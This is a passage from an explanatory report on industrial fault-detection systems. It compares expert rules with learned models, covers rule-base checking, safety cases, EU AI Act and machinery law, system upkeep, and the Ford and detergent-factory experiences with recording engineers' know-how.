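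Deep networks did better on some kinds of fault. In tests with one sensor at a time, Yugay and colleagues found that regression was best at detecting sudden jumps. When the fault changed the shape of a signal over a longer period, a neural network called KAN-AD did much better on the strict score, with 0.77 against 0.48. It also led on changes in trend, but by a smaller margin. Regression may be enough for a plant where the main concern is failed sensors or sudden pressure drops, while slow wear could justify a network.

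Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026), in *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, made a better case for neural networks, though for a simple type. They tested methods on 350 single-sensor series from industry and many other fields. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. A carefully tuned autoencoder scored 0.47, a simple linear network 0.42 and PCA 0.37. Three transformers, a more elaborate type of network, scored between 0.35 and 0.38.

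The averages hid large differences between data sets. On readings from body-worn motion sensors, two of the transformers scored 0.84 and PCA only 0.10. On data from the internet company Yahoo, PCA scored 0.81 and the autoencoder 0.47. The set-up also greatly affected scores. One network, TimesNet, had scored 0.18 in an earlier ranking but reached 0.40 after Coulaud and colleagues tuned it and let it examine overlapping stretches of data instead of separate ones. That gain is more than twice the autoencoder's average lead over PCA. The researchers also rescaled each series using all of its readings, including later ones, which a live alarm system couldn't do.

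More complex models clearly outperform simpler ones on some machines. *FactoryNet* (2026) reports results for a robot arm with 130 recorded signals, where PCA was among the weaker methods and several neural networks were among the strongest. A small network with only 24 signals also beat PCA, though it did not beat the best networks that used all 130. It predicted how hard the motors should be working from the movements the controller had requested, so an engineer's understanding of which signals drive which others made up for much of the missing data.

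These results show that a plant should try a method it can set up in a day, such as PCA, before paying for one that takes months. The more elaborate model is worth buying only if it beats PCA on the plant's own records. The results don't show that expert rules are as good as learning from data, because PCA, linear regression and autoencoders are all learned models.

### Few failures and new operating conditions

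Learned models differ in how many failures they need. A classifier that names the fault has to see labelled examples of each type, and a handful may not be enough. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture* includes a test on two air-handling units with six kinds of fault. Researchers trained a random forest on 7,200 normal samples and between 5 and 40 samples of each fault. Its scores were:

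| Faulty samples per type | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 0.176 |
| 30 | 0.169 |
| 40 | 0.169 |

Using eight times as many examples made no real difference, probably because normal samples still outnumbered each fault by at least 180 to 1. In another study from the same collection, a random forest scored 0.82 across 11 types of fault, so the method can work. The first plant would do better to start with an expert who can describe the six faults than with this classifier.

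A model trained only on normal operation doesn't need examples of failures, which are scarce. The district heating network and the Porto autoencoder were both trained this way, and Roelofs and colleagues accepted as little as 14 days of normal data. Such a model can detect a new kind of fault, though it can't identify its type. Testing the model still requires failures, and simulated ones are an imperfect substitute. Roelofs and colleagues cite work in which synthetic faults for district heating were not yet reliable enough to train a detector. Expert knowledge can reduce the data a model needs, as it did in the turbofan hybrid, but the physical model in that case was almost perfect.

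New operating conditions cause a different problem, because a model of normal operation will flag any change as an anomaly, including a new product, a replaced valve or an unusually cold winter. When maintenance had changed a substation's normal behaviour, Roelofs and colleagues discarded the training data from before the change and started again. This keeps the model accurate but leaves it with less training data just after a repair.

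Fixed rules also work less well when conditions change. Roelofs and colleagues describe thresholds in district heating as good for broad screening but prone to false alarms, or to extra manual checks, because heat use varies with the season and the customer. Hamilton and Ali list false positives and constant manual tuning among the main weaknesses of expert rules. A rule will work better under changing conditions if it uses the difference between expected and measured pressure, as in the earlier pump example, instead of the pressure itself.

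An average over the whole test can hide poor results on particular machines or in particular conditions. A plant with ten pumps can train a system on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each pump has been the test pump once. It can then list the failures caught and the weekly false alarms for each pump, with separate figures for start-up, winter and the month after a major repair. A system that does well on nine pumps but raises 30 false alarms a week on the tenth may still be worth using if the plant leaves it off for that pump.

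## Checking and approving the system

A trial covers only the situations that happened to occur during it. Knowledge-based systems have an advantage here, because software can check their rules against each other without any plant data. Take five invented rules for a pump with a vibration sensor, a bearing temperature sensor and a log of rebuilds:

1. If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is above 80 °C, then the bearing is worn.
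2. If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is above 90 °C, then the bearing is worn.
3. If vibration is above 6 mm/s and a crew rebuilt the pump within the past seven days, then the bearing is sound and the shaft is misaligned.
4. If the bearing is worn, then the oil contains metal.
5. If the oil contains metal and the oil filter is blocked, then the bearing is worn.

### Errors inside the rule base

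Rule 2 is redundant because any pump that meets its conditions also meets those of rule 1. Keeping it can cause trouble later. If the plant switches to a better grease and an engineer raises the limit in rule 1 to 95 °C, rule 2 will still diagnose wear at 92 °C.

Rules 1 and 3 contradict each other for a pump at 7 mm/s and 85 °C that came back from a rebuild yesterday. Some inference engines would act on whichever rule comes first, so the diagnosis would depend on the order in which someone entered the rules. The experts have to resolve this conflict, although software can find it for them.

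Rule 5 is unreachable because no sensor monitors the filter and no other rule concludes that it is blocked. A checking program finds such rules by looking for a source for each condition.

Rules 4 and 5 are also circular, which does no harm until the plant fits a filter sensor. Rule 1 might then diagnose a worn bearing, rule 4 would infer that there is metal in the oil, and rule 5 would treat the metal as evidence of a worn bearing. The explanation facility would cite metal in the oil even though nobody had tested it. If the bearing cooled and rule 1 no longer applied, rules 4 and 5 could still sustain the diagnosis. Rule 4 should request an oil test instead of assuming the result.

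To find uncovered situations, the program splits each reading at every limit in the rules. Leaving out the filter, that gives two ranges of vibration, three of temperature and two answers about the rebuild, or 12 cases. No rule changes its answer within a case, so one test of each is enough. Merging the two hot ranges and some rows with the same result gives this table:

| Vibration above 6 mm/s | Bearing above 80 °C | Rebuilt in past week | Diagnosis |
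|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Worn and sound |
| Yes | Yes | No | Worn |
| Yes | No | Yes | Misaligned |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Either | None |
| No | No | Either | None |

Producing no output is correct in the last row, but the two rows above it are gaps. For example, a hot bearing with little vibration may be short of grease. Sensors also fail, and allowing each input to be "unknown" raises the number of cases from 12 to 36.

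A computer can run the same check on much larger rule bases. The boiler feed pump table leaves most of its million or so combinations uncovered. Nobody could review them all, so engineers should start with those that have appeared in the plant's records.

### Replay and blind review

A rule base can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so the next step is to replay old records that its developers didn't use to write the rules. The replay should give the program only the data it would have had at the time. Suppose crews log Tuesday's rebuild on Friday. A replay that uses the rebuild date would let rule 3 apply on Wednesday, before the real program would have had any record of the rebuild.

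Many old records have no confirmed cause, so the plant needs experts' judgement for these. The reviewers should not be the people who supplied the rules. In the cold rolling study, they were the same people. The reviewers also should not know which diagnoses came from the program.

A blind review might use 40 past cases, each with one diagnosis from the program and one from an engineer, typed in the same format and shuffled. Suppose the reviewers accept 31 of the program's diagnoses (78%) and 33 of those from the engineer who does the job today (83%). The program's score would look poor without the engineer's for comparison, and a difference of two cases in 40 could easily be chance. Reviewers should write down their own diagnosis of each case before reading the other two, because a plausible answer is hard to ignore.

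### Checking a learned model

Replay and blind review work equally well on a learned model, but checking the model's internal logic is harder unless the model is very simple. The locomotive model described earlier has only three trained values, so a reviewer can check its logic by hand. Suppose the shop had recorded the size of the gap between the two gauges but not its direction. If the true fuel pressure is 31 psi and the locomotive's gauge reads 41, then *z* = 19 − 20.5 − 5 = −6.5, and the model's fault probability is 0.0015. With an accurate gauge, the same pressure gives 0.97.

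The three DELTA rules quoted earlier would also miss this fault, because rule 760 requires a reading below 38 psi. The rules have this gap even though they are readable, but a reviewer who thinks of a gauge that reads high can find it in a minute.

A neural network has too many weights to read this way, so engineers have to test it. They can raise the bearing temperature in old records and check that the predicted risk doesn't fall, disconnect a sensor, or feed in readings outside the range of the training data. For decision trees and small networks, software can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Someone must first write the property as a formula, which is easy for "the risk never falls as temperature rises" but hard for "the model recognizes worn bearings".

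Errors can also occur outside the readable rules. A sensor may report in the wrong units, or the code may not do what the rule's author meant. For example, the feed pump paper swaps the conditions for "rising" and "falling". A programmer who copied them would reverse every trend, and an engineer who reviewed only the fault table would not see the error.

Young and colleagues call the explanation mechanism crucial if users or industry are to accept an expert system. An explanation's value as evidence for approval depends on how it was produced. A rule trace records the steps that produced the answer, so an assessor can compare each step with the physics. An explanation generated afterwards for a neural network is an approximation, so somebody has to show that it matches the network in the cases that matter. If the railway uses the airflow rule from the Porto metro in place of the network,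 the assessor can approve the rule itself, and nobody has to show that it matches the network.

### When the output affects safety

If a program only advises a mechanic, and the plant's other protections don't depend on it, a wrong answer mostly wastes time and money. But people rely on a safety function to prevent harm, such as an automatic stop, or trip, that shuts down a pump before a hot bearing starts a fire. Advice can also become safety-critical without any change to the software. If a plant cuts bearing inspections from weekly to quarterly because the program monitors the bearings, a fault the program misses may go unnoticed for three months.

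For hazardous equipment, operators often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim for the pump might be that it will stop before an overheated bearing can injure anyone. The safety case would break that into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The sensor reads correctly (calibration records).
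- 95 °C is a safe limit (bearing tests and the manufacturer's data).
- The program applies the limit in time (code review and timed tests).
- The motor stops on command (regular trials).

If a neural network replaces the limit, the second claim becomes "the network recognizes every dangerous condition". The only direct evidence for this claim is the network's record on past cases, which may include few or no dangerous ones.

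The nuclear industry has been cautious about machine learning. Young and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "black box" techniques could not yet support the industry's safety-case practices. They also wanted supporting evidence for a commercial reason, because repairs, replacements and downtime on critical equipment are expensive. An engineer who proposes to shut down a feed pump has to justify the lost output, and a model score of 0.97 is a poor justification. Their statement about safety cases describes the practice of the time and doesn't show that a learned model could never be part of one.

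### Functional safety standards and a simple guard

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that use electrical or electronic equipment. It grades them by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that acts only occasionally, the level depends on how likely it is to fail when needed. The last column below shows how many tests in a row, all successful, would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough, assuming that the tests are independent and represent real demands:

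| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Successful tests required |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

IEC 61508 requires developers not only to test software but also to specify what it should do and trace each requirement through the design, code and tests. A learned model's weights have no such specification. The 2010 edition hardly covers AI. It lists AI for fault correction as one software technique, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and advises against it at SIL 2 to 4.

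ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, begins to fill this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is to have one part on requirements and another on examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, with extra detail on machine learning, so an expert system used for safety would generally be covered.

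The guard is the most practical of these arrangements for a plant. Suppose a learned model controls a pump's speed to save energy, and a separate device stops the pump if the bearing passes 95 °C. The safety case relies on the device, which works like the output checks described earlier but runs independently of the model. The device needs its own sensor, because a shared sensor stuck at 70 °C would give both the model and the device a false reading. The model must also be unable to change the limit.

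The model can still affect safety by changing how often the guard has to act. If the bearing passes 95 °C once in ten years and the guard fails one time in 100, the bearing will overheat unchecked about once in 1,000 years. If the model runs the pump so hard that the bearing passes 95 °C every month, it will overheat unchecked about once in eight years.

A guard also needs a safe state to switch to. Stopping a cooling pump to save its bearing could create a worse danger than the worn bearing. Some hazards are also hard to capture in a simple rule. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. A simple guard could stop the forklift for any nearby object, but then the forklift might hardly move in a crowded warehouse.

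### Is a good operating record better evidence?

One can reasonably argue that this approach trusts readable rules too much. An assessor may accept a reason that an expert has made up. A learned model that has run silently alongside the existing alarms on 200 pumps for two years has a measured rate of missed faults and false alarms, while a hand-written rule for a failure that has never happened has no record. On this view, a plant should approve whichever system has performed better, even if nobody can explain how it works.

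The main reply is that dangerous failures are too rare. A plant with ten relevant failures a year would need about 30 years to collect the 300 successes required for SIL 2. Thirty similar plants could collect them in one year, but only if they all used the same model under similar conditions. Retraining produces a different model, and the old record may not apply to it. Silent running also leaves some results unknown, because crews replace many bearings before they fail.

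A technician can test a simple trip without waiting for a real failure by feeding it a false reading of 96 °C and confirming that the pump stops. The technician can repeat the test every few months in case the equipment has deteriorated. This works because everyone knows which input should cause a stop. Engineers can test a learned model with simulated faults, but the result depends on how closely the simulated faults resemble real ones.

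However, neither the false reading nor readability shows that 95 °C is the right limit. For advice about common faults, a long operating record is better evidence than a persuasive set of rules. For rare and dangerous faults, a simple guard is easier to justify than a learned model because engineers can test it deliberately.

### Does EU law count an expert system as AI?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by whether it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 of the Act says that both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" can allow such inference, but it excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A traditional expert system seems to fit both descriptions, since it is knowledge-based but people write all its rules.

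The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems as AI and give early medical diagnosis programs as an example. They exclude programs that apply fixed rules without machine learning or logical inference, as well as "classical heuristics", such as a traditional chess program. DELTA, whose inference engine chained hundreds of rules, would almost certainly count as AI, while a single trip at 95 °C would not. The feed pump table is harder to classify because "matching" is one of the operations that the guidelines associate with knowledge-based AI, but looking up a row is also much like an ordinary database query.

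The guidelines are not entirely consistent, because they also refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes these different. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticized the version the Commission published that February. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

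A system built on hand-written rules may still fall under the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. It also keeps a concession that applies the Act's data-quality rules only to test data when a system involves no training.

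### High-risk systems, machinery and dates

The Act creates no obligations for most AI systems. Its strict requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply. Under the 2026 amendment, a component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or better performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

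Maintenance software could fall on either side of this line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment, count detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping that maintenance could cause harm. By contrast, the draft examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* treat predictive maintenance of a gas pipeline as outside the high-risk category because the pipeline's safety systems work independently.

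The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Until the Commission publishes final guidelines, a plant can best protect itself by recording which other safeguards would still work if the software failed.

Factory machines come under a separate law, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A safety component with fixed, hand-written rules isn't in this category, even if it counts as AI under the AI Act. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, points out that the manufacturer's risk assessment must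 also cover hazards from the ways a self-evolving machine is meant to change.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data but no longer changes in use. Intertek (2025) argues that it may, because the system's capability matters more than when the learning happened. But Intertek is a testing company that could gain from a broad reading, and the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests a narrower one. A manufacturer with such a model should ask an assessment body before finishing the design.

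The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain directly under the AI Act, so a chemical plant may have to deal with both laws. The dates are:

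| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for products still directly under it, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

High-risk systems already in use before the AI Act's requirements start will generally come under them only after a significant change to their design.

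Ståhl and Romani object that the amendment leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028, because standards can't create rights that the law lacks. The gap is real but smaller than they suggest, since the AI Act's requirements for products would not have applied before August 2027 even without the amendment, and outside assessment of self-evolving components begins in January 2027. Industry associations had asked to delay that assessment until at least 24 months after the Commission finished its guidance on it, but the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request.

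Great Britain has its own machinery law, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which has no special category for self-evolving components. Its nuclear site licences require operators to produce safety cases, whatever kind of software they use. Northern Ireland follows some EU product rules under the Brexit agreements. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) treats the July amendment as covered by those agreements, so a manufacturer selling the same pump controller in Belfast and Glasgow may need to meet two sets of rules.

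## Running the system: upkeep and the people who work with it

An approval applies to the plant as it was on the day of signing. After that, crews fit new parts, move sensors and change products, and the people who supplied the rules retire. If nobody updates the system, its answers get worse.

### How both kinds of system go out of date

Changes that make a system miss faults are more dangerous than those that cause false alarms, because they are harder to notice. Suppose a crew moves a pump's temperature sensor a few centimetres away from the bearing, so that it reads 8 °C lower. A rule that diagnoses wear above 80 °C now won't apply until the sensor would have read 88 °C in its old position. A learned model has the same problem, because it learned the link between temperature and wear from the old position. The only outward sign is fewer alarms, which looks like good news. If the crew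 had moved the sensor closer, false alarms would have risen and somebody would soon have complained.

When a plant installs new parts, engineers can update a rule-based system sooner than a learned model. If the plant switches to bearings that normally run at 85 °C, an engineer can find every rule that mentions bearing temperature and change it the same day. A learned model needs records from the new bearings, and it may be years before any of those bearings fail.

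When an expert leaves, the reasons for their rules may be lost. An engineer might find a rule to ignore vibration for the first hour after certain pumps start. Unless somebody recorded that these pumps carry hot liquid, the engineer can't tell whether the rule is still needed. Staff changes also affect learned models. A new mechanic may log as "looseness" what the previous one called "misalignment", so the labels change meaning partway through the records.

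Krause and colleagues warn that changes in the data may not be obvious at first. They identify retrofits, recalibration and the set-up of a new process as critical phases, when a person has to interpret the monitoring figures.

Some of that monitoring is easy to automate. Suppose the healthy pump's daily average temperature was 65 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C between days, and it averages 57 °C over the 16 days after the sensor moved. If the days are independent, the standard error is 4 / √16 = 1 °C, so a drop of 8 °C is far too large to be chance. The program can't distinguish a cooler pump from a moved sensor, but someone can check the work order to find out. Replaying old faults wouldn't reveal the problem, because those readings were taken at the old position. A sensible precaution is to link each rule or model input to its sensor, so that any job on the sensor prompts a check.

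### XCON's 6,200 rules

The best-known record of upkeep is for XCON, an expert system that worked out which parts each customer's computer needed. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, sold so many options that most orders were unique. XCON went into service in 1981 and had grown to about 6,200 rules by 1987.

Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment was the effort of keeping XCON's rules current, consistent and valid. He cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If the rules changed at the same rate, Digital's staff had to revise 2,500 to 3,100 of them a year, or 10 to 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but each change became harder, partly because a new rule could interfere with old ones. Digital therefore designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

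Histories of AI often credit XCON with saving Digital $25 million or $40 million a year. Those estimates came from the company, which had a reason to present the project as a success but no such reason to exaggerate the upkeep. Digital evidently thought the work was worth paying for, since its developers had been building such systems for a decade when they wrote *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

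XCON is close to the worst case for a plant, because a computer maker's catalogue changes much faster than a pump does. If a tenth of the 37 fault rules for the boiler feed pumps changed each year, an engineer would have about four to revise. Few early systems lasted long enough to provide a comparison. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described their program for turning astronomers' requests into detailed scheduling parameters as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational.

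### Ripple-down rules: two corrections

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules after struggling to maintain a program that interpreted thyroid tests. With this method, an expert corrects a wrong answer by adding an exception to the rule that gave it, never by editing an old rule. The program stores the case it got wrong with the exception.

Suppose the first rule for a set of pumps is that vibration above 6 mm/s and a bearing temperature above 80 °C together mean a worn bearing. The case stored with this rule is pump 3, which had a worn bearing two years after its last rebuild.

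Pump 12 then reaches 7.4 mm/s and 84 °C, three days after a rebuild and six hours after starting. The program diagnoses a worn bearing, but the fitter finds a misaligned shaft. The program lists the differences between pump 12 and pump 3, and the fitter picks the recent rebuild as the relevant one. The recent rebuild becomes an exception, and the program confirms that this exception doesn't apply to pump 3.

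A week later, pump 20 reaches 6.8 mm/s and 82 °C, one day after a rebuild. The exception applies, so the program diagnoses misalignment. But this pump carries hot liquid and has been running for only 20 minutes, and the fitter knows that it will come into line as it warms. Comparing it with pump 12, the fitter picks those two differences. The rules are now:

- If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is above 80 °C, the bearing is worn.
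  - Except that if a crew rebuilt the pump in the past seven days, the shaft is misaligned.
    - Except that if the pump carries hot liquid and has run for less than an hour, check again after an hour.

The program gives the conclusion of the last exception that applies. Pumps 3 and 12 keep their correct diagnoses, and neither correction can affect a pump that the first rule doesn't cover. The fitter therefore doesn't need to know what else is in the knowledge base. Needing to know this was the main difficulty with XCON.

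The disadvantage is repetition. The first rule doesn't cover a recently rebuilt pump with a cool bearing, so the fitter may have to enter the hot-liquid exception again elsewhere. A long list of exceptions can also hide an error in the original limit.

The measurements of effort come from pathology laboratories, where such programs add comments to test reports. At a Sydney hospital, experts added about 2,000 rules to PEIRS over roughly four years, at about three minutes each, or 100 hours in total. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) reported that one laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while the software interpreted six million cases. If each rule also took three minutes, the work came to about 28 hours a month.

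The three minutes include the time to write the rule but not the time to discover the mistake. A pathologist can often see from the report that a comment is wrong, but a mechanic may not learn the real cause of a vibration for weeks, if at all. A plant should therefore expect to spend more time confirming causes than writing rules.

### Retraining a learned model

A learned model is harder to correct with a single case. If the shop adds pump 12 to 5,000 old records and retrains the model, the predictions will hardly change. The model needs dozens of examples of recently rebuilt pumps and an input that records the rebuild. Giving the new case extra weight would help, but it could also change predictions that were already right for other pumps.

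Retraining is better for a change that affects everything at once. If the plant moves 50 sensors, an engineer maintaining a rule-based system might have to revise hundreds of limits, while a learned model can be retrained for all the new positions together once there is enough data. The plant should keep the old model and compare it with the retrained one on recent records before switching. It can also add exceptions to the learned model's output to fix problems quickly until the next retraining.

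The current model influences the labels used to train the next one. If crews inspect only the pumps that raise an alarm, any faulty pump the model misses may be recorded as healthy, and the next model will learn to miss such faults too. Inspecting a small random sample of pumps without alarms would expose some of these errors.

Krause and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that updates that improve an AI system can worsen how well people and the system perform together. Suppose a plant's old model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and all ten mistakes happen during start-up. The operators know this and correct every one. The new model gets the start-up cases right but makes seven mistakes on rebuilt pumps, which the operators don't yet know to look for, so more mistakes may go uncorrected even though the model is more accurate.

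| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 right | 93 right |
| Model with operators who keep their old habits | 100 right | 83 right |

The operators now overrule ten correct answers and accept seven wrong ones. Before an update, engineers should list the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and show them to the crew. Rule changes can also surprise operators, though an engineer can describe a changed rule in a sentence.

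### Ford's experienced engineers

All this upkeep depends on the plant still having people who can recognize a wrong answer. In June 2026, Ford executives said the company had given too little attention to such people. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told reporters that Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" expected AI and its written design requirements to produce a high-quality product. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* quotes both men. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that Poon also said many veterans had left before their knowledge could improve the tools.

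Over three years, Ford hired or promoted about 350 experienced specialists, some of them former employees and some from suppliers. They trained younger engineers and reworked the AI tools. Ford (2026) reports hiring roughly 300 veterans into vehicle engineering, who have no daily production duties and run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. The company has said little about how the specialists changed the AI tools, so outsiders can't tell whether they wrote rules, corrected training data or chose different inputs.

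On 25 June, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a study of new vehicles by the market research company JD Power. JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees after 90 days and added repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, followed by Nissan with 156 and Buick with 162.

Ford's published statements don't support the many headlines saying that it replaced these engineers with AI and then had to take them back. In one statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford says it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and anyone promoted from within had never left. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, reports that Ford had laid the engineers off for AI. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) says they are refining the systems that were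 supposed to replace them, but also that Poon was vague about why people had left. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs to simplify management.

*Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, also went further than Ford's statements. It classed the case as an AI incident on the grounds that AI use had directly led to defective vehicles. Ford's executives said that the tools had failed to deliver the expected quality, but not that they had caused the defects.

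Poon's explanation is plausible, because a veteran may remember how three similar parts failed, while a design requirement specifies only what a part must do. But the JD Power result can't show how much the specialists contributed, because Ford made many other changes. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader. It also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier and expanded its software testing. *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026) describes daily engine teardowns and a rise in the design target for engines and transmissions from 10 years to 15. Ford was also using more AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an AI vision system with more than 1,000 cameras now checks connections at 33 plants.

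Ford's improvement may have other causes. Its score improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles in a year, about 24 more than the industry average, which improved by 17, from 192 to 175. Ford says its biggest gain was in infotainment and credits software improvements. Reviews of mechanical parts would hardly explain that gain. The study also includes complaints about design, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement. Ninety days is too short to show whether a bearing or a gearbox will last.

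Ford's recall figures are less flattering. Ford set a record in 2025 with 153 recalls covering 12.9 million vehicles, according to The News International's *Ford major move to cut engine recalls* (2026). Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths*, counts 249 recalls covering 28.0 million vehicles over two years. If those years are 2025 and 2026, Ford had issued 96 recalls in 2026 by early December, fewer than in 2025, but they covered more vehicles, about 15 million.

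Galhotra fairly describes recalls as a "lagging indicator", because many concern vehicles designed before the specialists arrived. A better test would compare parts that went through the new reviews with similar parts that did not, after the same number of years on the road.

### Knowledge sharing in two detergent factories

Ford could pay specialists to spend their week on design reviews and training, but most plants ask operators to share what they know between other jobs. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, studied this over two years at two European detergent factories, whose production lines switch between more than a hundred products. They tested four versions of an assistant. The first, in 2021, was a researcher playing the assistant over a headset, and the last was a chatbot based on GPT-3.5.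 They then analysed 251 comments from operators, managers and technicians.

Participants expected the assistant to save time, mainly by showing how a colleague had solved the same problem before. One operator estimated that a team lost half an hour a day on each line, or about 6% of an eight-hour shift. The researchers took this as a sign that earlier solutions were hard to find. They didn't measure whether the assistant saved time, and each test in the last two phases lasted only 15 to 30 minutes.

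Operators disagreed about surveillance. The assistant's second version used cameras to track where operators stood so it could suggest the nearest machine. The workers' council approved the cameras, but one operator refused to take part and somebody put a sticker over a lens. Another operator wanted enough cameras to cover the whole line. Several saw no privacy problem because most of the data didn't identify anyone. Kernan Freire and colleagues conclude that some operators may not feel safe objecting openly, so formal approval is weak evidence of consent.

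Some knowledge was also hard to share. One operator restarted a stopped line by pouring water over a canister, a trick not found in any manual. In an earlier study the researchers cite, operators writing training material left out such informal methods and recorded the standard procedures. Mechanical problems were often easier to photograph than describe. Some operators doubted that a single best practice existed, because they adjusted the line to each product and had their own techniques. They were more willing to learn from others when a fault had stopped production than when they were tuning the line's speed.

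Managers wanted detailed entries, but operators wanted short ones. Managers suspected that people who left reports blank were lazy, while operators said they had no time and the existing reporting system was unreliable. One factory's standard work instructions dated from about 2003, and an operator there said that keeping records current took "so many man-hours, and you just don't have those".

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so complaints that the assistant misunderstood questions may no longer apply. But a better model doesn't remove the reluctance to contribute. Hemmer and colleagues used a newer model and found that engineers were more eager to consult a knowledge graph than to add to it.

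### Who gains from recorded know-how

Recording know-how takes an expert's time and may make the expert easier to replace, while most of the benefit goes to novices and the company. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. A Ford engineer asked to improve an AI tool could reasonably wonder why. Rosenholtz writes that Ford brought the veterans back temporarily to train their replacements, but in its statement Ford describes them as working alongside newer staff and gives no end date.

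Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers union, argues that workers should share the financial gains from automation. That would give experts a direct reason to contribute, but the company would have to measure the gains, which neither Ford nor the detergent factories have done for recorded knowledge. It is simpler to give experts paid time to record what they know, or to agree in writing that managers won't use the entries or the location data to judge individuals.

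Kernan Freire and colleagues cite Xerox's Eureka project as a success. Service engineers recorded and checked each other's repair tips and helped design the system, and local champions encouraged its use. It reportedly saved Xerox $100 million. It is unclear from the project which of these measures mattered most, but engineers who wrote tips could also use everyone else's, an opportunity that experts who supply the rules for a conventional rule base often lack.

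### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to a system that is often wrong. One manager at the detergent factories thought two or three bad experiences might put operators off the assistant. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, Bliss and colleagues found that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct.

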